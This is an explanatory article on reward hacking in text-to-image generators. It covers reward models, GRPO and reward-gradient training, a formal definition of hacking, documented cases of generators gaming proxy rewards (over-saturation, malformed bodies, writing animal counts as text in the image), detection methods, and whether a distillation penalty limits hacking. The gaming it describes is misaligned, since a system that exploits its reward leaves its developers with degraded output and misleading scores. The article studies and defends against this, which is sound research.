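# Reward hacking in image generators, and whether distillation from a teacher limits it

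## Training an image generator against a reward

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train them on very large sets of captioned images, and many then train them further to produce pictures that people prefer. People can't judge every picture made during this further training, so developers use a reward model, which is a network or rule that scores each image, usually together with its prompt, in place of a human judge. Training then changes the generator to raise that score. Sometimes the score rises while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

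Distillation, which developers use to speed up image generation, may limit reward hacking. It trains a fast generator, the student, to reproduce the output of a slow, full-quality one, the teacher. Since 2025 several groups have run distillation and reward training at the same time, on the theory that a student tied to its teacher cannot drift far toward images whose only merit is a high reward score. Whether the theory holds depends on how these generators work, what the rewards measure and how a reward changes a generator's weights.

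### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, close relatives that both work by removing noise. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here t runs from 0, the clean image, to 1, pure noise. A network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and learns by regression to predict the velocity ε − x₀, the direction from the image to the noise. Many images could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the best prediction is an average over them. The clean image implied by that average is blurry when t is near 1 and sharp when t is near 0.

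Generation runs the process backwards. It begins with pure noise, and each step moves the picture a short way against the predicted velocity v, from noise level t to a slightly lower level s:

xₛ = xₜ − (t − s)·v(xₜ, t)

The prediction is accurate only near the current point, because the path from noise to image curves and a long straight step leaves it. Samplers therefore take many short steps, typically 32 or 64 according to *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026), and every step is a full pass through a network that may have billions of parameters. A common technique called classifier-free guidance requires more computation because it runs the network with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. With guidance, the open model Z-Image needed about 100 network evaluations per picture before its developers shortened the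 process (*Z-Image*, 2025). *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft's Mage Team, 2026) reports that on a single A100 graphics processor, the ordinary model takes 4.37 seconds per image and a four-step version takes 0.59 seconds.

The theory of these models has a second way of describing what the network learns. At any noise level the noisy images form a probability distribution, and the score is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ). It points in the direction in which a small change would make the noisy image more probable fastest. For a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at the point 2 is −2, a push back towards the middle. Nobody can compute the density of all photographs, but removing Gaussian noise yields its gradient anyway, a standard result that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, sets out. With the mixture above, the score equals the average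 noise behind xₜ, with its sign reversed, divided by t. Every trained diffusion or flow model therefore supplies an estimate of the score at each noise level. Two generators can be compared at the same noisy image through their scores, although neither density is known, and the distribution matching loss used in distillation depends on that comparison. (The word "score" has this technical meaning from here on. The number that a reward model gives is a "reward".)

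### What the rewards measure

The best-known reward models come from people's choices. Annotators saw images generated from the same prompt and marked which they preferred, and a network then learned to give the preferred image the higher number. The usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers image a to image b:

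P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The formula uses only the difference, so the absolute level of a reward means nothing by itself. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) were all trained with a ranking loss of this kind. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes how their underlying networks differ. PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, while ImageReward starts from a similar network called BLIP. HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, is often used in recent training runs. Aesthetic predictors are simpler. They use a small network to rate how good a picture looks from CLIP's numerical representation of it, without using the prompt.

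The scales are unrelated. The last column of the table gives the averages that *MEND* (2026), a paper on a new training method, lists for the model Z-Image-Turbo on one set of test prompts.

| Reward | Starting network | Considers the prompt | Average for Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | 22.86 |
| HPSv2.1 | CLIP | yes | 0.295 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | 0.97 |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP features | no | 5.42 |

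A gain of 0.06 is therefore negligible on PickScore but very large on HPSv2.1. Training Z-Image-Turbo directly on HPSv2.1 raised its score on that metric from 0.295 to 0.357.

Newer reward models are fine-tuned vision-language models, which are chatbot networks that accept pictures. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one on pairwise choices and another on absolute ratings from 1 to 5. The second assigns each rating a probability and uses the weighted average as its reward, so a picture with a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 receives 4.4. Generators trained on the absolute ratings produced better-looking images with fewer artefacts. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because a pairwise choice records which picture is better but not how good either one is. They show sample pictures as evidence but report no count of votes.

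*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two rule-based rewards, each of which checks a specific property of the image. For counting, an object detector finds the objects and the reward is 1 − |found − requested| / requested, so an image with four apples scores 0.8 if the prompt asked for five. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the image, and the reward falls with the number of character edits needed to correct the transcription. A sign that should read BAKERY but reads BAKRY needs one edit in a six-letter word, so it scores 0.83. These rules are reasonable measures of counting and spelling, but an image can satisfy them and still be ugly.

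He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, conclude that both learned and rule-based rewards are imperfect proxies. A learned reward is accurate only for images like those it was trained on, and a rule covers only the attribute it checks. Hong and colleagues tested learned rewards on 202 pairs of images they had assembled, each with one clean image and one with visible structural errors, and counted how often each reward model scored the clean image higher. HPS did so for 53% of pairs, which is close to chance, and ImageReward for 68%. The aesthetic predictor did so for only 42%, so it favoured the damaged image more often. Because the pairs test only one kind of fault, the figures don't measure how well these models agree with people in general, but they do show that a generator could make such errors without losing reward.

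### Policy gradients and the group-relative advantage

The reward is computed only when the picture is complete, so training needs a way to assign credit to the earlier steps. DDPO, a method from 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step, the generator receives the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy picture, and its decision is the slightly cleaner picture that comes next. If the sampler includes some randomness, each decision has a probability, and training can raise the probability of the decisions that led to high-reward pictures. This is a policy gradient method, where "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever makes the decisions, here the generator. DDPO needs only a number as the reward, so the reward can come from a detector or a text reader as well as from a neural network.

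Most recent work uses a descendant of this idea called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was first developed for language models. Liu and colleagues adapted it to flow-matching generators. The ordinary sampler for these generators is deterministic, so a given starting noise always produces the same picture and there are no probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a random sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and corrects for it with the score, so that the distribution of pictures at every noise level stays the same. To save time, they also cut the sampling steps from 40 to 10 during training, but kept 40 for final use.

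GRPO generates a group of G images from one prompt and compares each with the rest of its group. The advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four images of the same prompt receive HPSv2.1 rewards of 0.27, 0.29, 0.29 and 0.35. The mean is 0.30, the deviations are −0.03, −0.01, −0.01 and +0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.03. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.00, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the steps that produced the fourth image more likely and the steps that produced the other three less likely, especially those that produced the first.

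The division can also magnify errors in the reward model. Rewards of 0.297, 0.299, 0.299 and 0.305 give exactly the same four advantages, though the differences between the rewards are ten times smaller and may be only error. Training then pushes the generator just as strongly towards the fourth picture. Xu and colleagues drop prompts whose images all earn nearly the same reward because, they say, such prompts teach little. This filter also removes the groups in which the division would magnify error most.

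The advantage enters an objective that, for each denoising step, has the form

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ)·A) − λ·KL(current model ‖ reference model)

where ρ is the ratio between the step's probability under the current weights and under the weights that generated the group. The clip stops any one update from gaining by moving that ratio far from 1. The last term is a regulariser, an addition to the objective that restrains changes the reward alone would favour. It penalises departure from the reference model, normally the generator as it was before reward training, and the penalty weight λ sets its strength. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it comes in two directions:

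- Reverse KL averages log(p_student / p_teacher) over the student's own samples, and heavily penalises output that the teacher finds improbable.
- Forward KL averages log(p_teacher / p_student) over the teacher's samples, and heavily penalises leaving out what they contain.

The formula above uses the reverse direction, with the reference model in the teacher's place. Xu and colleagues call this direction "forward", but most of this literature uses "reverse".

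Rule-based rewards can produce very large gains. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and its accuracy in rendering text from 59% to 92%. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, does not use step probabilities. It adds fresh noise to finished pictures and repeats the regression used in the original training, but pulls the predictions towards well-rewarded pictures and pushes them away from poorly rewarded ones. It works with any sampler, including a deterministic one.

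### Backpropagation through the reward model

When the reward model is itself a neural network, the generator can be trained directly on the gradient of the reward. The chain rule gives the derivative of the reward with respect to every pixel, and through the pixels with respect to every weight in the generator. A policy gradient uses only a picture's score from the reward model, such as 0.29, whereas the direct gradient also uses the direction in which each part of the picture would have to change to raise that score.

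Carrying the gradient back through all 40 or 50 denoising steps takes a great deal of memory, because each step is a pass through a large network. Two methods from 2023, summarised in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reduce the memory needed. ReFL, published together with ImageReward, stops partway through denoising, predicts the clean picture in one jump and sends the gradient back through that jump alone. DRaFT-K runs the full process but carries the gradient back through only the last K steps. In tests by DRaFT's developers, DDPO needed more samples than DRaFT for the same improvement.

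That ranking has held up. Lin and colleagues compared seven training methods on one few-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using shared code, and found the reward-gradient methods most effective wherever the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute. Many useful rewards don't meet those conditions. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026), for example, the detector-based GenEval reward is computed outside the chain of differentiable operations, so it provides no gradient.

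The efficiency of reward gradients may also make reward hacking more likely. A gradient taken through the reward model shows how to raise the score, whether that means improving the pictures or exploiting the model's errors. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier paper which hypothesised that ReFL and DRaFT are for this reason more prone to reward hacking than policy gradients. Policy-gradient training can also lead to reward hacking, as all the hacked runs that Hong and colleagues describe used reinforcement learning without reward gradients.

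### Few-step students

Distillation reduces the compute needed for sampling by training a student model to generate images in fewer steps. One early form, progressive distillation, trains a student to cover two of the teacher's steps in one, then repeats the process with the student as the new teacher. Consistency models learn to jump from any point on a sampling path straight to its end. MeanFlow and related methods learn the average velocity over a long interval instead of the velocity at one point. If that average is correct, a step of any length lands exactly where the curved path would have led. Adversarial distillation adds a second network that is trained to distinguish the student's images from real ones. Distribution matching distillation uses the scores described above to compare only the student's and teacher's output distributions, so the student can follow a different sampling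 path. Students trained with these methods typically need between one and eight steps.

Developers want speed and preference training together for more than one reason. Users wait less, and so does the training run: reward training needs fresh pictures from the current generator at every update, and Lin and colleagues note that producing them usually dominates the cost when the sampler takes many steps. A short sampler also leaves fewer passes for a reward gradient to travel through. The combination is not automatic, however. GRPO and DiffusionNFT assume a network that predicts the velocity at a point, and a MeanFlow-style student predicts an average. When Lin and colleagues applied three existing methods to such a student without modification, each reached a lower best result on a held-out test than a version adapted to the student. (A held-out measure is a test or human judgement that played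 no part in the training reward.)

Reward training and distillation can be done in sequence or together. Microsoft's team trained Mage-Flow on rewards first, then distilled the reward-trained model into a four-step student. Z-Image's developers combined the reward and the distillation loss in a single stage, which cut the number of evaluations from about 100 to 8, and they credit the distillation loss with preventing reward hacking.

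### What large models are trained with in 2026

DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT date from the period of smaller generators and are now mainly of interest as predecessors of current methods, though training with the reward gradient has returned with few-step students. Large models in 2026 are trained in several stages, with several rewards at once. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with a form of GRPO, using separate fine-tuned vision-language models to judge faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. They normalised the advantages separately before adding them, so that no reward would dominate merely because its numbers were large. A separate branch of the project, described in *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), distilled the same base model from 40 steps to 4 evaluations by distribution matching. Mage-Flow was trained with DiffusionNFT on about 20,000 prompts, with a text reader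 as the only judge for lettering prompts and a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model with written criteria as the only judge for the rest. After its combined stage, Z-Image was trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse images without a separate reward model, and then with GRPO.

Papers from the same year, including *MEND*, still commonly train on PickScore or HPSv2.1. Much of the controlled evidence on reward hacking therefore concerns small CLIP-based rewards used one at a time, and may not fully apply to a panel of large judges. Reward hacking still occurs with better judges, however. Xu and colleagues found that training on all 40 sampling steps quickly led to reward hacking, and images visibly degraded within a few iterations.

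### A formal definition of reward hacking

The definition most useful here comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Let R be the true reward, which nobody can write down, and R̃ the proxy used in training. Let π₀ be a reference policy, and let J(π, R) be the average reward R that a policy π earns. The proxy must first deserve the name: among the things π₀ does, R̃ and R must be positively correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward than π₀, and the proxy is hackable if this happens at the optimum:

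J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for some π that maximises J(π, R̃)

In one example, a traffic simulation, self-driving cars are trained to maximise average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when people drive normally, but this correlation fails for the trained cars. They block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely and average speed rises, while the cars on the ramp never arrive.

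The correlation requirement excludes trivial cases, such as a proxy that was the opposite of the goal from the start. The reference policy sets the threshold, because if the optimised system does worse than the original, the developer would have been better off not optimising it. Skalse and colleagues had earlier defined what makes a proxy impossible to hack, and found that such a proxy essentially had to be the true reward up to scaling, which no practical reward is. A paper by He and colleagues applied the inequality to image generators, with π₀ as the generator before reward training.

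The definition is stricter than everyday usage because it counts a run as hacking only if quality falls below the starting point. In *MEND*, a run on PickScore continued to 200 updates. The trained reward kept rising while the gains on held-out measures flattened, and one of those measures, HPSv3, peaked at update 60. That is wasted optimisation and perhaps an early symptom of hacking, but without a fall below the starting point it does not meet the definition. The definition is also too lenient, because J is an average over single pictures. A generator that produced the same excellent image every time it was given a prompt would not count as hacking. Liu and colleagues treat such a collapse of variety as a form of reward hacking. They saw it when they trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, although their measures of image quality did not fall.

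The true reward also can't be measured directly, so every experiment has to use held-out measures or human votes instead. Liu and colleagues used four automatic measures, including ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. Such measures are proxies too, and they are often related. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor all depend on CLIP, so a picture that exploits a flaw in one may well exploit the same flaw in the others.

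## What over-optimised image generators produce

What a hacked picture looks like depends on the reward. Hong and colleagues studied this by training one generator several times and changing only the reward. They used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model: it predicts a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words, and doesn't remove noise. They trained two versions, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps on the same prompts, with one of four rewards:

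- HPS, which estimates how much people would like the picture
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds objects by name
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO combined

During training they followed eight automatic measures. The three reward models were among the eight, so every run had at least six held-out measures.

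### Gains on one measure, losses on others

Each run improved on its own reward and on similar measures. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic predictor's rating but lowered results on Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved object matching but lowered HPS, the aesthetic rating and DeQA, a measure of technical image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward produced smaller and steadier changes. For the HPS run on the smaller model, Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps, because its measures began to collapse shortly afterwards.

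These curves don't prove reward hacking by themselves, because a run that produces less vivid colour but more accurate object counts may just have been optimised for a different goal. Stronger evidence comes from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates finished pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Its prompts often require knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. ArtifactReward is an additional reward that Hong and colleagues designed to penalise damaged images.

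| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
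| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The HPS run is the clearest case. GPT-4o rated its images more beautiful than the original model's, but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. The overall WISE score, which weights consistency at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%, fell from the original model's 0.469 to 0.451. This drop meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if GPT-4o's ratings stand in for the true reward.

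None of the other 7-billion-parameter runs lowered the overall score on this benchmark. Grounding DINO training left it unchanged, and the ORM and combined runs raised it. At 1 billion parameters, every reward-trained model beat the original on all three ratings, perhaps because the smaller model started so low (0.355 for realism) that even a crude reward could correct real faults. Hong and colleagues call reward hacking "clear and pervasive" in their runs. The benchmark supports a narrower claim, that one run ended worse overall than it began and several others improved on average while acquiring new faults.

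### The typical faults of each reward

The faults are easier to see in the pictures than in the averages. Training on HPS produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, but the pictures eventually became over-saturated and unrealistic, with misplaced or poorly formed objects. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes built around a central object, as one would expect from a reward for recognisable objects, because an isolated object is easier to detect and an elaborate setting adds no reward. Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the over-saturation, since most of the gain still came from HPS.

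One group of faults appeared under all four rewards. Tennis rackets bent into impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, the outlines of objects overlapped, and in one picture a human body had a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call these faults structural artifacts and argue that current rewards are all poor at detecting them.

### What a near-chance reward implies for training

Hong and colleagues tested for the blind spot with the 202 pairs of clean and damaged images mentioned earlier. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled which one contained artifacts. For each pair, a reward model scored 1 if it gave the clean image the higher reward, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it gave the damaged image the higher reward.

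| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Damaged image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Choosing at random would give a split at least as uneven as HPS's about one time in three, so the test gives no good evidence that HPS can detect these faults. The aesthetic predictor's result is harder to attribute to chance, since random choices would give a split at least that uneven about one time in fifty.

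Suppose training compares a clean and a damaged picture 100 times. At 53% accuracy, HPS pushes the generator towards the clean picture 53 times and towards the damaged one 47 times, a net 6 pushes towards the clean picture. A perfect reward model would give a net 100, ImageReward gives 36, and the aesthetic predictor gives 16 towards the damaged picture. This count is simplified, because training also responds to the size of each score gap, which can be misleading too. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the clean picture 0.227 and the damaged one 0.290. In a group of just those two pictures, the group-relative advantage would be +1 for the damaged picture and −1 for the clean one.

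A reward that ignored structure completely would not itself favour damaged pictures, but training on it could still produce them in two ways. First, if damaged pictures tend to have more of something the reward measures, such as stronger colour or an extra recognisable object, training increases both together. Second, reward training changes weights that the generator uses for everything it draws, so its ability to draw hands and rackets can deteriorate as a side effect. The reward provides almost no signal to restore that ability, so the signal has to come from elsewhere, such as a penalty for leaving the original model's distribution.

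Grounding DINO and ORM fail differently, by giving both pictures the same reward on more than 70% of pairs. These ties give training no signal to favour the clean picture. Grounding DINO, for example, gave both handbag-and-toaster pictures 0.9, so the damage did not lower the reward. When the rewards differed, the clean picture scored higher 78% of the time with Grounding DINO and 74% with ORM.

### ArtifactReward

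Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without changing its weights. They began with a plain question about whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure collected the images that the model misjudged, used a language model to suggest what had gone wrong, rewrote the question accordingly and kept the best versions for the next round. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability of the answer "no", taken as a share of the two possible answers:

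R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the picture earns 0.75.

The 80% accuracy may be optimistic, because Hong and colleagues developed the question on about 200 labelled samples and describe no separate set of test pairs. The training runs are better evidence, because they were evaluated on benchmarks that were not used to write the question. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the larger model's realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the original model's 0.547. Realism also rose in every other configuration, at both model sizes. On EvalAlign's faithfulness measure, which reflects whether a picture is physically and semantically plausible, HPS training lowered the larger model's score from 0.869 to 0.854, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 1.068.

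Aesthetic ratings, by contrast, fell in every run that included HPS, for example from 0.653 to 0.582 at 7 billion parameters. Adding ArtifactReward to ORM also lowered them slightly in the larger model. Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, part of the earlier aesthetic gain was itself inflated, because GPT-4o had rated images higher for being saturated. The pictures might also have become plainer in ways that people would regret, but the paper reports no human votes that could settle this.

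### The same pattern in diffusion models

Janus-Pro has no denoising process, so its results might not apply to the generators that distillation is meant to protect. But reports of reward hacking in diffusion models go back to the first methods for training them on rewards. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DDPO, describes two examples, both with Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one, the reward was the image's file size after JPEG compression. The generator first added sharp edges and fine texture, which are hard to compress, and eventually produced only noise. In the other, prompts asked for a certain number of animals. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals.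 One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

DRaFT, which trains on the gradient of the reward, had similar problems. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, trained on the aesthetic predictor with 45 animal names as prompts. The pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Training on HPSv2 made pictures more colourful and less photographic, as it later did with Janus-Pro. A larger run on three rewards at once sometimes produced elaborate pictures when the prompt was for a simple drawing. When Clark and colleagues repeated the file-size experiment, one picture showed an octopus with more than eight arms.

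These experiments used a small, outdated generator. Larger generators have the same problem, though the faults are often subtler. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates each common reward with a colour bias in FLUX.1-dev: reddish tones for HPSv2, purple for PickScore and overexposed areas for ImageReward. Images from models trained with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, often had glossy surfaces and bright outlines.

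Shen and colleagues also found that hacking depends on which stage of denoising is trained. They trained on PickScore using only the first quarter of the noise levels, only the last quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three resulting pictures and marked the worst one as hacked if it looked too smooth, too saturated or short of detail. Training on the last quarter, when colour and texture take shape, led to far more hacked pictures than training on the first. Because annotators could mark only one picture per prompt, the comparison is a poor measure of how often hacking occurs overall.

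Some faults affect a picture's content or style. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes human figures appearing in scenes whose prompts didn't mention people, apparently because the reward model rated pictures with people more highly. It also describes a drift towards anime when the prompt left the style open. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that 3D generators can produce objects with several front faces, because the reward comes from a model that judges flat images.

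The newest detailed evidence comes from much stronger models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. Their own preference model had 27 billion parameters and was trained on about 5 million human votes, but it did not prevent over-optimisation. When they used either that model or PickScore as the only reward, the reward kept rising while picture quality soon levelled off and then declined.

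They then added rewards for following the prompt and examined 205 failures of the best resulting model. The generator repeatedly wrote garbled text that nobody had requested, in one case on a napkin, and replaced requested styles with cinematic photorealism, even when the prompt named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow. The generator in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* drifted the opposite way, towards anime. The two projects used different rewards and different generators, so we can't tell which caused the difference. But the results do show that over-optimised generators don't share a single "hacked" look that a general filter could remove.

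### How researchers detect it

The usual way to detect hacking is to save copies of the generator during training and plot the training reward alongside a held-out measure. Both normally rise at first. Hacking is likely if the training reward keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, the held-out measure was PickScore, which rose with the training reward early on, then stagnated or declined in long runs. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward and used the aesthetic predictor as a held-out measure. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic rating dropped within 25,000 reward evaluations, although they judged the damage mild. For their main examples, they looked at the pictures and chose the last copy saved before the pictures deteriorated.

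When an image generator is trained on one reward model, a higher score on a related one is hard to interpret. When Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on PickScore alone, its average HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Better pictures could explain the rise, but so could flaws that the two reward models share, since both are fine-tuned from the same version of CLIP.

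Agreement between reward models can be misleading, as human ratings show. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, then had annotators grade pictures for 500 prompts on a four-level scale. The last column gives the share of pictures rated "excellent", the top grade, for overall quality.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | Rated excellent |
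|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.87 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.90 | 3.1% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 6.02 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 6.19 | 29.4% |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised scores on all three held-out reward models as well as the training reward, but people gave fewer of their pictures the top grade. SRPO, the method Shen and colleagues propose, uses the difference between a picture's rewards under a desirable and an undesirable description, so that biases common to both cancel. Its pictures did far better in human ratings, although their HPSv2.1 score did not change. The comparison has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues were testing their own method against rivals and wrote the ReFL code themselves, and the falls of about two percentage points concern only the top grade. Even so, a developer who relied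 on the three held-out rewards, without human ratings, would have wrongly concluded that ReFL and DanceGRPO had improved the pictures.

Shared networks can't be the whole explanation, since ImageReward starts from BLIP, not CLIP. Shen and colleagues point out that common reward models were trained on the output of older generators and measure only broad qualities. They also cite earlier findings that several of these models give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail. A generator that smooths its pictures could therefore raise its scores on all of those models at once. A fall on a related measure is more informative than a rise, because it happens despite shared flaws that tend to push both scores up.

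General vision-language models offer a more independent check. Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and then GPT-5.4, to compare pictures from each trained model with pictures from the original for 1,000 prompts, showing every pair in both orders so that position would not affect the result. FLUX.2-dev trained only on their own preference model had a win rate of 51% with Gemini and 42% with GPT-5.4. The version trained only on PickScore had win rates of 46% and 52%. Each judge rated a different run as worse than the original, so a small difference from one judge is not enough to diagnose hacking. The results were clearer on a second generator, Ideogram-4, where training on either preference model, with an added reward for correct lettering, gave win rates between 27% and 40% with both judges.

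Once researchers know about a fault, they can look for it directly. Ban and colleagues used one detector for garbled text and another for drift towards photorealism. The second compares each new picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because a single picture doesn't show whether the style has shifted. They also compared ways of using such detectors in training. With their own preference model as the main reward, giving extra reward for passing the detectors produced a win rate of 53% with Gemini, while using the detectors as a veto produced 63%. The veto cancels any positive preference reward for a picture with a detected fault, but adds no reward for avoiding faults.

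However, the veto did not improve overall quality, since the same training without detectors had reached 64%. It changed which pictures won. Clean lettering made up 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without it. Ban and colleagues could write these detectors only because they had examined the failures of an earlier run, so the veto would miss a new fault until somebody noticed it.

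## What a penalty for leaving the teacher's distribution can and cannot prevent

An over-optimised generator often produces images that the original model would almost never have made, such as a human body with a bear's head. Many defences therefore penalise the generator for leaving the original model's distribution. A distillation loss can serve as this penalty, with the teacher as the original model. How well it works depends on the details of training, but there is an exact formula for the distribution that a perfectly trained student would reach.

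### The reward-tilted distribution

Take a single prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the teacher produces image x, q(x) the probability that the student does, and R̃(x) the reward used in training. With a reverse KL penalty of weight λ, the student should maximise

Σ q(x)·R̃(x) − λ·Σ q(x)·log(q(x) / p(x))

The first sum is the student's average reward and the second is the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of where the maximum lies. Since R̃(x) equals λ·log exp(R̃(x)/λ), the two sums combine into one:

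−λ·Σ q(x)·log( q(x) / [p(x)·exp(R̃(x)/λ)] )

The quantities in square brackets generally don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

p*(x) = p(x)·exp(R̃(x)/λ) / Z

In terms of p*, the objective is −λ·KL(q ‖ p*) + λ·log Z. Z does not depend on the student, and the KL divergence is zero when q equals p* and positive otherwise. So if Z is finite, the best possible student has exactly the distribution p*. This reward-tilted distribution is the teacher's distribution with each image reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

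*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same result by calculus. Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero, with a multiplier c to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, gives

R̃(x) − λ·(log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1) + c = 0

and solving for q(x) gives p* again.

The algebra also works in reverse, which is how Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, use it for image generators. They start with the reward-tilted teacher as the target for a few-step student and expand the divergence from it:

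KL(q ‖ p*) = KL(q ‖ p) − (average reward of q)/λ + log Z

Distilling from a reward-tilted teacher is the same as distilling from the ordinary teacher while maximising the reward. Training on both losses at once therefore has a definite target, the tilted teacher's distribution, but that target may not be a good one.

### What the formula implies for a pair of images

Z is hard to compute for images, but it cancels when one probability is divided by another. He and colleagues state the result as Proposition 1 of their paper. For any two images a and b,

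p*(a) / p*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] · exp( (R̃(a) − R̃(b)) / λ )

Suppose a contains an artifact and b is sound. The artifact becomes as common as the sound image when its reward advantage reaches

R̃(a) − R̃(b) = λ·log( p(b) / p(a) )

The reward advantage an artifact needs to become as common as a sound image grows only with the logarithm of how much rarer it is under the teacher, so even extreme rarity gives limited protection. If the teacher produces the artifact a thousand times less often than the sound image, the required advantage is 6.9λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. If the teacher produces it a million times less often, the required advantage only doubles, to 13.8λ. With a smaller advantage, the artifact remains rarer than the sound image.

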